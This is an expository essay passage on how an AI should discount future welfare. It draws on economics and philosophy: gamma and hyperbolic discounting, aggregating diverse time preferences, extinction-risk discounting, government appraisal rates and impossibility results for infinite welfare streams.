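Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to the opinions of 2,160 economists. Their preferred rates for the benefits of slowing climate change averaged about 4% a year, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rates. Averaging the weights over such a curve gives a simple formula for the rate that applies in year t:

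R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

Here μ is the average of the rates and σ their standard deviation. With the survey's figures, the rate falls as follows.

| Years ahead | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in that year | 4.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

A benefit a century away keeps 12% of its value on this schedule, compared with 2% at a constant rate of 4%. The schedule's rate declines over time even though every economist in the calculation believes in a constant one.

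Those rates are for money, so part of the spread reflects different views about growth and returns. A more recent survey of about 200 experts, by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, asked about pure discounting separately. *Harnessing uncertainty*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, closely approximates their answers with a 65% chance that δ is zero and a 35% chance that it is 3.15%. The average of those rates is 1.1%, which would give welfare in 500 years a weight of 0.004, whereas averaging the weights that the two rates produce gives 0.65. An AI that deferred to these experts would have to know which average to take, since averaging the weights makes welfare in 500 years count about 150 times as much as averaging the rates.

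Weitzman (1998) had earlier made a similar argument about the unknown future return on capital in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. But the result seems to depend on the direction of the calculation. If the return is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, £1 due in a century is worth 19p today on average, as if the rate were 1.7%. Yet £1 invested today grows on average to £67, as if the rate were 4.3%. In *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) find that the conflict disappears once people adjust their spending optimally, and that the long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value. But in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2014) objects that no standard social preference generally supports Weitzman's simple rule.

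An AI unsure about δ has a similar problem, and no market return to help it. Suppose it assumes that a life in 2100 is worth 1 whichever rate is right. A life in 2200 is then worth 0.19 in expectation, so about five people in 2200 count as much as one in 2100. If it instead assumes that a life in 2200 is worth 1 whichever rate is right, a life in 2100 is worth either 2.7 or 131.5, and it takes 67 people in 2200 to equal one in 2100. The AI has the same doubts about δ in both cases. An AI acting in 2100 would probably set the values equal in 2100, but in 2150 the same reasoning would lead it to set them equal in that year, and it might then change its mind.

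### Why the group changes its mind

Suppose the AI has a medical reserve that can save 100 people in 2150 or 250 people in 2200. In 2100, using the average of Maya's and Tom's weights, it values saving the first group as much as saving 35 lives in 2100, and the second as much as saving 47, so it plans to keep the reserve until 2200. In 2150 it still serves Maya and Tom equally, or two successors with the same rates. The first group now counts as 100 lives and the second as 87, so it uses the reserve then. The AI has reversed its decision even though Maya preferred saving the 250 at both dates and Tom preferred saving the 100.

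A large group of people can discount inconsistently even if each member is consistent. Jackson and Yariv show that if the members' yearly discount factors, 1/(1+δ), are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to welfare t years away is exactly 1/(1+t), the hyperbolic formula that produced the reversals in the previous section.

Averaging isn't the only way to combine preferences, and another method might avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv prove that none does, given these assumptions:

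- Each person discounts exponentially at a constant rate, and everyone evaluates the same stream of benefits over time.
- A single smooth formula ranks the streams for the group.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency, which they define as follows: the ranking of two streams stays the same if both move later, and it ignores any periods in which the streams are identical.

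A formula that meets these conditions must use the discount rate of some member of the group. If no two members share a rate, it must also give each benefit the value that member gives it, which makes that member a dictator.

The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must discount exponentially at one rate. Suppose no member has this rate. If it is lower than everyone's, the group will accept some delay that every member rejects, and if it is higher than everyone's, the group will refuse some delay that every member wants. Either choice violates unanimity.

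The harder case is a rate in the middle, such as 3% for Maya and Tom. Here the proof uses a plan that changes welfare at three dates. For example, a plan might add 1 unit of welfare now, take away 12 in fifty years and add 20 in a hundred years.

| Rate | Gain now | Loss in 50 years | Gain in 100 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, 1% | 1 | −7.30 | 7.39 | +1.10 |
| Tom, 5% | 1 | −1.05 | 0.15 | +0.11 |
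| AI, 3% | 1 | −2.74 | 1.04 | −0.70 |

Tom likes the plan for its gain now, and Maya likes it for its large gain in a century. The AI, which is supposed to be a compromise between them, rejects it. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a plan for any rate that isn't somebody's own. A similar construction shows that the group must also share the dictator's view of how much each benefit is worth.

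The people alive in fifty years would object to this plan because they lose 12 units. Feng and Ke's Pareto condition also counts later generations, so it lets the AI reject the plan, and a single rate is possible without a dictator. An AI that acts only for living people can't reject the plan on these grounds, because it has no independent reason to consider the objection.

The AI also can't simply take the median rate or put each decision to a vote. Jackson and Yariv describe three people: one who cares only about the present period, one who gives each period half the weight of the one before, and one who doesn't discount. The three vote on two changes to an existing three-period plan. Change A adds 1 in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. Change B adds 2, takes away 6 and adds 3.

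| | Value of A | Value of B | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only | +1 | +2 | B, A, no change |
| Halves each period | −0.5 | −0.25 | no change, B, A |
| No discounting | +1 | −1 | A, no change, B |

A beats no change by two votes to one, B beats A, and no change beats B. An AI that followed the majority could keep switching among the three options, and one that used the median person's rate would reject A even though two of the three people prefer it to no change.

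Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to act as planners and choose for others. The planners distributed coloured tokens that stood for benefits at three dates, and the recipients exchanged them for cash at rates that imitated different degrees of patience. About three-quarters of the planners were more impatient about immediate benefits than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the experimenters' definition. Millner and Heal point out that in experiments of this design nobody revisited a decision after time had passed. The planners' choices depended on how far away the benefits were, but that doesn't show that they would have abandoned a plan.

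### Letting each person's share change

Millner and Heal make the same complaint about the theorem. Its definition of time consistency also requires time invariance, so the group must apply the same weights whatever the date. If it may give up time invariance, it can keep its plans without a dictator. The condition is that each person's share of the say in year τ is proportional to

starting share × 1/(1+δ)^τ

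where δ is that person's own rate. The formula works because the AI of 2100 already gives Maya 87% of the combined weight on welfare in 2150. If the AI of 2150 starts from that figure instead of returning to 50%, it values the 250 people in the reserve example at 136, prefers them to the 100, and leaves the reserve closed. By 2200 Maya's share is 98%.

This may look unfair to Tom, who gradually loses his influence. Millner and Heal defend it with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. A planner gives each twin half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner later gave the twins equal weight again, it would take some of Bertha's savings for Ada to spend. Most people would think Ada has already had her share. The changing weights account for this and are equivalent to fixed weights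 on each twin's welfare over the whole period since the inheritance.

The same formula is harder to defend for an AI that is unsure which rate is right. If the AI was 50% confident in the 1% rate in 2100, it would have to act in 2150 as if it were 87% confident, despite having learned nothing since. It could say that 2100 remains the year in which it set the values equal, but then it would need a reason to favour that year.

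The defence also weakens when the population changes. Suppose Tom's great-grandson is alive in 2200 and also discounts at 5%. Under the formula, he and people like him get 2% of the say, because impatient people had more influence a century earlier. But he received none of the benefits Tom got from that influence, so we can't say he has had his share. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes decisions between generations better. In their example, a country discovers oil that will last for generations, and its citizens disagree about how much to leave in the ground. They predict that each generation will probably make a new bargain among its own members, without considering what earlier generations wanted, but they don't claim that it should.

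Perplexed's AI would follow the oil country's practice, so it would reverse some of its plans even if people's discount rates never changed. Disagreement within each generation is enough to cause the reversals.

Millner and Heal also describe the option of adding up the lifetime welfare of everyone, whenever they are born. People's impatience then affects only how the AI spreads benefits over their own lifetimes, and the designers choose how much a person born in 2100 or 2200 counts. Plans stay consistent even as the population changes. However, living people must set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter, and Perplexed wanted the AI to learn those opinions.

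### Agents that remember

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) derives the same changing weights from the theory of artificial agents. Engineers in reinforcement learning usually assume that a reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened before. Pitis shows that this assumption fails when an agent combines objectives with different discount factors.

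His example is an agent that must work or play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan, so the agent plays and intends to start work at the next step. But at the next step it faces the same choice with the same rewards, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of these plans.

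The general theorem requires the combined preference to follow the usual rules of rational choice under uncertainty, stay consistent over time, and rank two plans equally whenever every objective does. The method of combining must also work for any set of objectives and give weight to each one. No combined preference can meet all these conditions without depending on history, unless the objectives have equal discount factors.

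The proof values one change to tomorrow's plan in two ways. Let the change be worth D₁ to the first objective tomorrow and D₂ to the second. The objectives have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. If the agent discounts each objective separately and then adds them up, the change is worth

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

today. If it adds them up first and then applies a single discount factor γ, the change is worth

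γ × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal for every possible change. A change that affects only the first objective requires γ to equal γ₁, and one that affects only the second requires γ to equal γ₂. γ can't equal both if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After the agent has played once, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Starting work now is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective. If the discount factors are constant, as they are here, it only needs to count the steps since launch.

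Pitis warns, however, that a consistent agent carries out the preferences of its first period forever, which economists call "first period dictatorship." Giving each later generation some weight of its own doesn't solve the problem when there are infinitely many generations. Their weights have to add up to a finite total, so some finite number of early generations ends up deciding everything. He considers this a strong argument against relying on consistency for long-term policy, since living people should not be stuck with their ancestors' preferences.

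He proposes two compromises. One lets the people of a given moment commit the agent for a fixed number of steps, after which the weights return to their starting values. The other, which he prefers and calls historical discounting, mixes inherited weights with new ones at every step:

new weight = η × inherited weight + (1 − η) × present generation's weight

The inherited weight is already adjusted for the objective's own discount factor. If η is 1, the first period's preferences determine all later choices, and if η is 0, each period's choices follow only that period's preferences. Pitis tests the idea on an agent whose preference shifts, over ten steps, from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps.

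| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first decision-maker gets nearly everything it wanted, and later ones still eventually get what they want. The first decision-maker loses little by giving up control of the distant future because it discounts that future. It would lose much more if its discount rate were near zero.

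Maya and Tom can use the same compromise. Suppose η is 0.98 a year, each new generation is split equally between the two rates, and the AI scales the weights so that Maya's stays at 1. The share of the total weight held by people with Tom's rate, such as his great-grandson, then falls from 50% to 28% by 2150 and levels off at 26%.

The AI would still change some plans. If the reserve could save between 185 and 287 people in 2200, an AI that returned to equal shares in 2150 would plan to keep the reserve for them, but then use it for the 100 instead. With historical discounting, the AI would reverse its plan only if the reserve could save between 185 and 215 people. A higher η would narrow this range further, but would also give the dead more influence over the living. At η = 0.98, the influence of any one year's people halves about every 34 years, so the designers also have to choose a discount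 rate for past preferences.

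## Should the rate stay fixed when risk and foresight change?

Many of the reasons people discount the future come from their own limits. They age and die, can't see far ahead, and have little influence on what happens a century from now. A long-lived AI would have fewer of these limits at launch and might overcome others as it improved. Tim Tyler opposed building a discount rate into an AI mainly for this reason.

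For example, Tyler said he would much rather receive an inheritance from his grandmother now than years later, because he would be younger and fitter. Someone who had stopped ageing would no longer have that reason. Tyler also spent more time thinking about tomorrow than about the same day next year, although next year mattered to him too. He could predict tomorrow better, and he would have another chance to prepare for next year when it was closer.

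Suppose an engineer measured Tyler's impatience, found a rate of 5% a year and wrote it into an AI's final goals. An AI that improves itself will normally try to keep its final goals, so it would still discount at 5% after it had learned to forecast two centuries ahead. Tyler called the likely result "a handicapped superintelligence".

The same person can seem to discount at different rates on different days. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) describes a lawyer, paid by the hour, who buys a quick sandwich on weekdays but queues for a better lunch at weekends. The lawyer likes good food equally on both days, but waiting on a weekday costs more in lost pay. Similarly, a starving animal has more reason than a well-fed one to eat at once, because it is more likely to die before the next meal. A designer who treated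 either behaviour as a fixed preference would be wrong once circumstances changed.

### Chess and go

Tyler's main illustration was computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, aimed to win the whole game, but at the first move it did not examine positions in which a pawn had crossed the board and become a queen, because they were too far ahead for it to search. Weaker programs search even less far, so they take pieces offered as bait and miss sacrifices that would help them later. They look impatient, but the same program, with the same goal, plays more patiently on a faster computer.

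Perplexed replied that chess was a bad example, because a win after fifty moves is worth as much as a win after five. This is true, but it helps Tyler's case, since a program can then behave short-sightedly without any discounting in its goal. Perplexed also thought Tyler had cause and effect backwards, and that agents don't predict the distant future because they don't care about it. That may be true of some people, but a chess program would look further ahead if it could.

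Perplexed preferred the example of a man who plays the board game Go in a coffee shop, gaining one unit of welfare for each win and losing one for each defeat. Roughly every six months a small stroke turns 5% of his wins into losses, and roughly once a year a new insight turns 10% of his losses into wins. Perplexed suspected this kind of uncertainty would not justify discounting, but had not done the calculation.

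Let p be the share of games he wins. If strokes and insights come at random, but at those average rates, the expected yearly change in p is

−0.1p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 − 0.2p

so p drifts towards one half wherever it starts. Now suppose he takes a lesson that makes him slightly better. The gap between his results with the lesson and without it shrinks by about 18% a year, and after ten years only 14% of the benefit is left. He should therefore discount the lesson's later effects at a constant rate, just as Tyler would expect. But a win in ten years is still worth one unit to him, so Perplexed was right that the uncertainty doesn't make later welfare less valuable.

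The 18% also applies only to lessons. If he could instead buy a guaranteed unit of welfare every year, that benefit would not fade. A reader of the online essay *In Defence of Temporal Discounting in Longtermist Ethics* made the same point about policy, arguing that the effects of trying to influence politics become very uncertain after five or ten years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and preventing extinction might matter indefinitely.

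The essay argues that people living today matter as much as Cleopatra did, but that she should have ignored them because she could not predict how her actions would affect them. It therefore recommends discounting as a way of making decisions, though not as a judgement of what lives are worth. This is reasonable for Cleopatra, but uncertainty doesn't always reduce the expected effect of an action. If engineers think the waste store's leak in 2200 could injure between 0 and 2,000 people, with an average of 1,000, the AI should still count 1,000 injuries.

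### What should the AI learn from people?

Tyler suggested a way to tell instrumental discounting from pure discounting. If a man adopts a safer way of life and becomes correspondingly more patient, his impatience was instrumental. If his discount rate stays the same, at least part of it was probably pure. More generally, one could predict how steeply someone would discount because of ageing, the risk of death and uncertainty alone, and treat any difference as pure discounting.

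Tyler accepted that an agent could have a pure discount rate and needn't justify it to anyone, though he saw no sign of one in himself. Perplexed accepted that much discounting is instrumental. They disagreed mostly about how much discounting would be left after subtracting the instrumental part, and whether an AI should keep the remainder.

Perplexed's compromise, an AI that learns its discount rate from people and revises it as they change, needs the same subtraction. When people choose between benefits now and later, they allow for their own deaths and for the chance that a promise will be broken. An AI that copied their overall rate would allow for human lifespans and human ignorance even when neither was relevant. For example, a person's risk of dying matters if the benefit is meant for that person in forty years, but not if it is meant for whoever is alive in 2200. Revising the rate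 as lifespans change would keep it up to date with people's limits, but the AI needs to allow for its own limits.

### From a yearly risk to a discount rate

Risk can produce exactly the weights of exponential discounting. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, start from the yearly hazard rate of extinction, given that humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving to year t is

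(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. If the hazard rate is always h, this becomes (1 − h)^t, which equals 1/(1+δ)^t when δ is h/(1 − h). A constant hazard rate of 1% therefore has the same effect as a discount rate of 1.01%.

The weights are exponential only if the risk stays the same. Suppose humanity faces a hazard rate of 1% for 50 years and 0.01% afterwards. The table shows the chance of survival with and without this drop.

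| Years ahead | 1% every year | 1% for 50 years, then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.55 |

An AI that kept discounting at 1% would give people in year 1,000 about 1/13,000 of the weight they should get. No single rate fits the last column, because the equivalent constant rate falls from about 0.26% over 200 years to about 0.06% over 1,000.

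A changing hazard rate doesn't make plans unstable, because each risk is tied to a calendar year. If people are still alive in year 50, the AI divides all the remaining weights by 0.61, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Time consistency still allows the AI to change its plans if it learns that the danger is greater or smaller than it thought.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

In practice, an AI would not know the hazard rate exactly. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate can make discounting hyperbolic. The reasoning is the same as when an AI averages the weights of people with different discount rates. Call a possible hazard rate λ, and suppose that its probability density is

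(1/k) × e^(−λ/k)

so that low rates are the most likely and the average is k. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic formula.

If the hazard rate is uncertain but averages 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 50%, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 1%. The chance of surviving a thousand years is 9%, compared with less than one in 20,000. In most of those long futures, the hazard rate turns out to be low.

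Story and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this explanation of human impatience. Participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically as the delay increased. This would make some hyperbolic discounting a sensible response to doubt about whether the reward will come.

A changing discount rate also needn't cause the reversals that hyperbolic discounting is known for. The earlier AI with rolling weights of 1/(1+t) gave up its plan to take 11 units of welfare in year 11 instead of 10 units in year 10. Suppose instead that the weights come from an uncertain hazard rate with an average of k. Surviving T years is evidence that the rate is low, and lowers the AI's average estimate to k/(1+kT). If k is 1, the estimate falls to 1/11 by year 10. The 11 units a year later are then worth 10.08, so the AI still prefers them to the 10. Its plans stay stable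 because it updates its discount rate after every safe year.

The AI can learn more from humanity's survival about old dangers than about new ones. Humanity has gone two hundred thousand years without being wiped out by an asteroid, which is good evidence that such impacts are rare but almost no evidence about the risk from a technology invented last year. An AI that steadily lowered its discount rate just because nothing had gone wrong yet could badly underestimate a new risk.

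The uncertainty also affects how long humanity can expect to last. In one online debate, an essayist assumed that the risk of catastrophe would settle at about 1 in 10,000 a year and calculated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years. A commenter thought civilisation was more likely than not to reach a stable state with almost no risk. If there is even a 50% chance that the yearly risk falls to one in a million, the expected future is hundreds of thousands of years. An AI that used the essayist's figure as a fixed discount rate would give almost no weight to nearly all of that time.

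### Extinction discounting

Chichilnisky and colleagues use the term "extinction discounting" for weighting each generation only by the probability that it will exist. They credit the economist James Mirrlees with the first clear statement of the rule, in 1967. Under this rule, everyone who is born counts equally. As with other discounting, later generations can have more combined weight than the present one if the population grows faster than the weights fall. If the expected number of people who ever live is infinite, total weighted welfare may have no definite value.

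The Stern Review's 0.1% discount rate is an example of extinction discounting. It is quite a pessimistic forecast, even though critics thought it was very low for a discount rate. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to nearly a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Anyone justifying a 5% rate in the same way would have to believe that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out in that time.

The philosopher Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends the rule to other events that would make a policy irrelevant. He allows a planner to include an event in the discount rate if it meets two conditions:

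- The event's probability is independent of everything in the model that the planner is using to compare policies.
- Once the event has happened, the outcome has the same value whichever policy the planner chose.

When comparing climate policies, he counts three such events. He takes Stern's 0.1% for extinction from causes unrelated to climate. He adds 0.01% for people leaving Earth, and another 0.01% for people staying but living in a way that climate policy doesn't affect, such as under domes. The total is 0.12% a year. A plague doesn't qualify, because its death toll depends on the size of the population, which earlier policies may have changed.

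These estimates are tentative, and the top of his range for extinction looks too low. He matches a 50% chance of extinction by 2100 to a rate of 0.42% a year, but that rate gives only about a 34% chance even over a full century. A 50% chance over a century would require a rate of about 0.7% a year.

Parfit objected that discounting for probability makes distant harms look less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo answers with a coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails. We can value the toss at £5 without thinking that either outcome pays £5. In the same way, we can give a later person's welfare less weight now without thinking that it will matter less when it comes. The philosopher John Broome would rather list the possible futures, with a value and a probability for each, because that makes the assumptions clearer. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal,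 but points out that a planner would then need to decide how good or bad extinction is. With a discount rate, the planner only needs to know that extinction would be equally good or bad whichever policy was chosen.

This is an advantage for economists with simple models, but less so for an AI that can consider thousands of possible futures. The two conditions also make a single rate hard to justify. If everyone moves to another planet, the leak from the waste store will no longer injure anyone, so the AI may discount the benefit of sealing it for that possibility. But people could take a new vaccine with them, so the AI should not discount the vaccine's benefits for the same reason.

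### When the AI can change the risk

The first condition fails most clearly for dangers the AI can influence, and a powerful AI could influence many of them. Suppose welfare is 100 units a year for as long as humanity survives, and the hazard rate is 1% a year. The expected total welfare is 100/0.01, or 10,000 units. The AI can then choose a safety programme, a risky technology or neither.

| Choice | Welfare per year | Hazard rate | True expected total | Total with the risk fixed at 1% |
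|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety programme | 95 | 0.5% | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| Risky technology | 110 | 2% | 5,500 | 11,000 |

The safety programme is easily the best choice and the risky technology the worst. But an AI that used a fixed discount rate to account for extinction risk would rank them the other way round, because it would count each option's effect on yearly welfare but not on survival.

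No other discount rate would solve this. The safety programme gives less welfare than doing nothing in every year that people are alive, so it loses whenever both options have the same weights, whether the rate is 0.1%, 5% or changes over time. The AI has to give later years more weight when it evaluates the programme than when it evaluates doing nothing. One participant in the original debate pointed out that treating the risk of death as a basic preference doesn't work when a decision can change that risk.

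Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a related problem in how people discount the future. They distinguish a person's own yearly risk of death, m, from the yearly risk of human extinction, M. People who care only about themselves multiply the value of later consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay. If they care equally about all their descendants and the population is steady, births offset individual deaths, so the yearly factor is just 1 − M. With m at 1.25%, raising M from 0.1% to 1% increases the yearly discount from about 1.3% to 2.2% for selfish people, and from 0.1% to 1% for altruistic ones.

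They conclude that people become less patient when they recognise a danger of extinction, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. The only exception they allow is when people believe a particular measure will lower the risk. This is a big exception, since few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail.

The value of a precaution also depends on how long it works. Suppose a precaution lowers this year's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and has no later effect. In the example above, it is worth 10 units of welfare if the risk in later years is 1%, but only 2 units if that risk is 5%, because people who survive this year can then expect a shorter future. The paradox holds in this case even though the precaution works. But a measure that permanently halves the hazard rate doubles the expected future whether the rate starts at 1% or 5%, so giving up almost half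 of each year's welfare for it would be worthwhile in either case. Greater danger therefore weakens the case for temporary protection, but not necessarily for lasting protection.

If alarming news about extinction risk made people less patient, an AI that learned its discount rate from them would copy their higher rate and might cancel long-term safety work just when the danger had become clear. To avoid this, it would have to separate the part of their rate that reflects fear of extinction from any pure discounting, and put its own estimate of the danger into its forecasts.

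### Counting the same danger twice

Keeping the two separate also prevents double counting. Mintz-Woo warns that a planner may include a risk in the discount rate only if the model doesn't already include it. Suppose the AI forecasts that the waste store will injure 1,000 people in 2200 if anyone is alive, and that the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. The expected number of injuries is 366. If the AI then discounts that figure by another 1% a year "for extinction", it gets about 135. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the same mistake has a much smaller effect, reducing 905 expected injuries to about 819.

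This mistake could be harder to notice if the AI learned its discount rate from people. Some respondents in the American polls chose to save people now because the future was uncertain, so their measured discount rates already included some allowance for risk. If an AI adopted those rates and also discounted for its own forecast of extinction risk, it would double count risk without any obvious error in its code. An AI that had to record the reason for each part of its discount rate would be less likely to make this mistake.

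### How governments set their rates

Governments have had to decide whether to keep a discount rate fixed, although they usually discount consumption, not welfare. The UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public projects, sets out a schedule of falling rates in advance, mainly because future rates are uncertain. The standard rate was still 3.5% when Freeman and Groom reviewed it in 2026. It falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, and keeps falling until it reaches 1% after 300 years. On this schedule, a benefit of £1 million in a century is worth about £51,000 today, compared with £32,000 at a constant 3.5%.

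The schedule of declining rates starts again with each new appraisal, so officials assessing a project in 2056 would apply the highest rate to its first 30 years, as officials do today. If the rates declined only because a hazard might turn out to be low, 30 safe years would be a reason to start at a lower rate.

The Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk is ten times the figure in the Stern Review, but it covers much more than extinction, including wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete. It may be a sensible allowance for a power station that could be out of date in forty years, but it is a poor one for the waste store, because people in 2200 will still need to avoid being poisoned, whatever technology they have.

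The United States has changed its rates more abruptly. In 2003, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, recommended rates of 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a version that used 2%, mainly because returns on government bonds had fallen. The new version also used lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated as part of a deregulation drive. A benefit of $1 million in a century is worth about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%.

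Later Americans' prospects did not worsen enough in those two years to explain the second change. A revisable rate can therefore change for reasons unrelated to risk or foresight, and an AI's rate could do so if the people in charge of it wanted more for themselves. Designers could reduce this danger by letting new evidence change the AI's forecasts of risk, but requiring a separate, more public decision to change how much it values later people's welfare.

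## Can an AI that does not discount still choose?

Discounting can also keep welfare totals finite. If the future never ends, an AI that adds up welfare without discounting may find that every option has an infinite total, so it can't tell which is best. Chichilnisky and colleagues report that Kenneth Arrow accepted this argument for discounting with some reluctance. He wrote that Koopmans had given a "crushing answer" to anyone who wanted to treat all generations alike.

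### The player who never stops studying

Perplexed illustrated the problem with a simpler version of the Go player, who still wins or loses one unit of welfare per game but has no strokes or insights and expects to play forever. If he plays quickly, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time. If he plays slowly, it takes an hour and he wins 70%. Over a 40-hour week, he gains 24 units on average by playing quickly and 16 by playing slowly. Quick play is clearly better, but he can't tell that by comparing totals over all time, because both are infinite.

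He could compare weekly averages instead. But a local professional also offers lessons. A week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps him from playing that week, and turns 1% of his losses into wins from then on. The first week therefore costs him 74 units and brings in 0.96 units a week afterward, so it pays for itself in about 77 weeks. Later lessons help less, because he has fewer losses left to convert, but each still has a finite cost and an endless benefit. However many he has taken, he should take one more. If he always does, he never plays again and loses 50 units a week forever.

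Discounting prevents this by making an endless benefit finite. Let β be the discount factor, 1/(1+δ), and let S be the value of receiving u units in every period:

S = u + βu + β²u + β³u + …

Multiplying both sides by β gives the same series without its first term, so S − βS = u, and therefore

S = u/(1 − β)

At a discount rate of 5% a year, one unit a year forever is worth 21 units. The player can now compare each lesson's benefit with what they give up to take it, and at some point the next lesson isn't worth taking.

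| How he values the future | Weeks of lessons before he plays |
|---|---|
| 5% discount rate | 188 |
| 1% discount rate | 339 |
| 0.1% discount rate | 566 |
| No discounting, 5% chance of dying each year | 183 |
| No discounting, 40 years in all | 239 |
| No discounting, 1,000 years in all | 565 |

Discounting gives a planner finite totals to compare and makes one plan the best. Some of the alternatives below can compare futures that never end but still leave the planner without a best plan.

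### Equal treatment and endless futures

Economists usually describe an endless future as a list of numbers, one for each generation's welfare. They would like to rank one future above another if some generation is better off and none is worse off (the strong Pareto condition). They would also like to treat generations equally, so that a future is just as good if generations swap their levels of welfare.

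If infinitely many generations may swap places, equal treatment and the Pareto condition contradict each other. Suppose every second generation is well off (1) and the rest are not (0), which gives the list 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Now let the first generation become well off too. By the Pareto condition, this is an improvement. But both lists contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we can rearrange either into the other, and equal treatment makes them equally good. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) gives this conflict as the reason economists require equal treatment only when finitely many generations swap places.

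Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that even with this weaker condition, a complete and consistent ranking with both properties can't be continuous. In a continuous ranking, if one future is better than another, it stays better when every generation's welfare changes by a small enough amount. Suppose there are generations at every whole level of welfare from 0 to 100, and one further generation falls from 100 to 0. By swapping welfare among these 102 generations, we can turn its loss into a loss of one unit for each of a hundred generations. If later generations have finer gradations of welfare, we can spread the same loss in tenths of a unit, then hundredths, and so on without end. A continuous ranking would then have to rank the future with the loss as no worse than the one without it, which violates the Pareto condition.

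Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement in 2003 and found that there is still no formula that gives each future a numerical score so that better futures always score higher. This is true even if each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1. For every real number, we can choose a pair of futures, the second with one more well-off generation than the first, so that both futures in a larger number's pair are better than both in a smaller number's pair. The second future in each pair must score higher than the first, which leaves a gap between their scores, and no two gaps can overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are fewer fractions than real numbers, so there can't be a separate gap for every real number. This is awkward for an AI designed to maximise a number, though an AI could still compare futures two at a time without scoring them.

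### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. He started from a rule that ranks one future above another if, after some finite swap, it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, so he used the axiom of choice to rank the rest. The axiom lets mathematicians assume infinitely many arbitrary selections without giving a rule for making them.

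Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proves that this step is unavoidable. He considers complete, consistent rankings that treat generations equally and prefer any future in which every generation is better off. When welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, the axioms economists ordinarily use can't establish that such a ranking exists, and nobody can describe one explicitly. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, state his condition as requiring the ranking to count it as an improvement whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, find that an even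 weaker Pareto condition doesn't avoid the problem.

Fatalini and Serafin quote one economist's complaint that such a ranking exists but "is invisible to us". They think these rankings are still worth studying because equal treatment and the Pareto condition are attractive, and they prove that the rankings need less of the axiom of choice than a fair voting system for infinitely many voters does. This advances set theory but doesn't help a programmer, who can't give an AI a ranking that nobody can describe.

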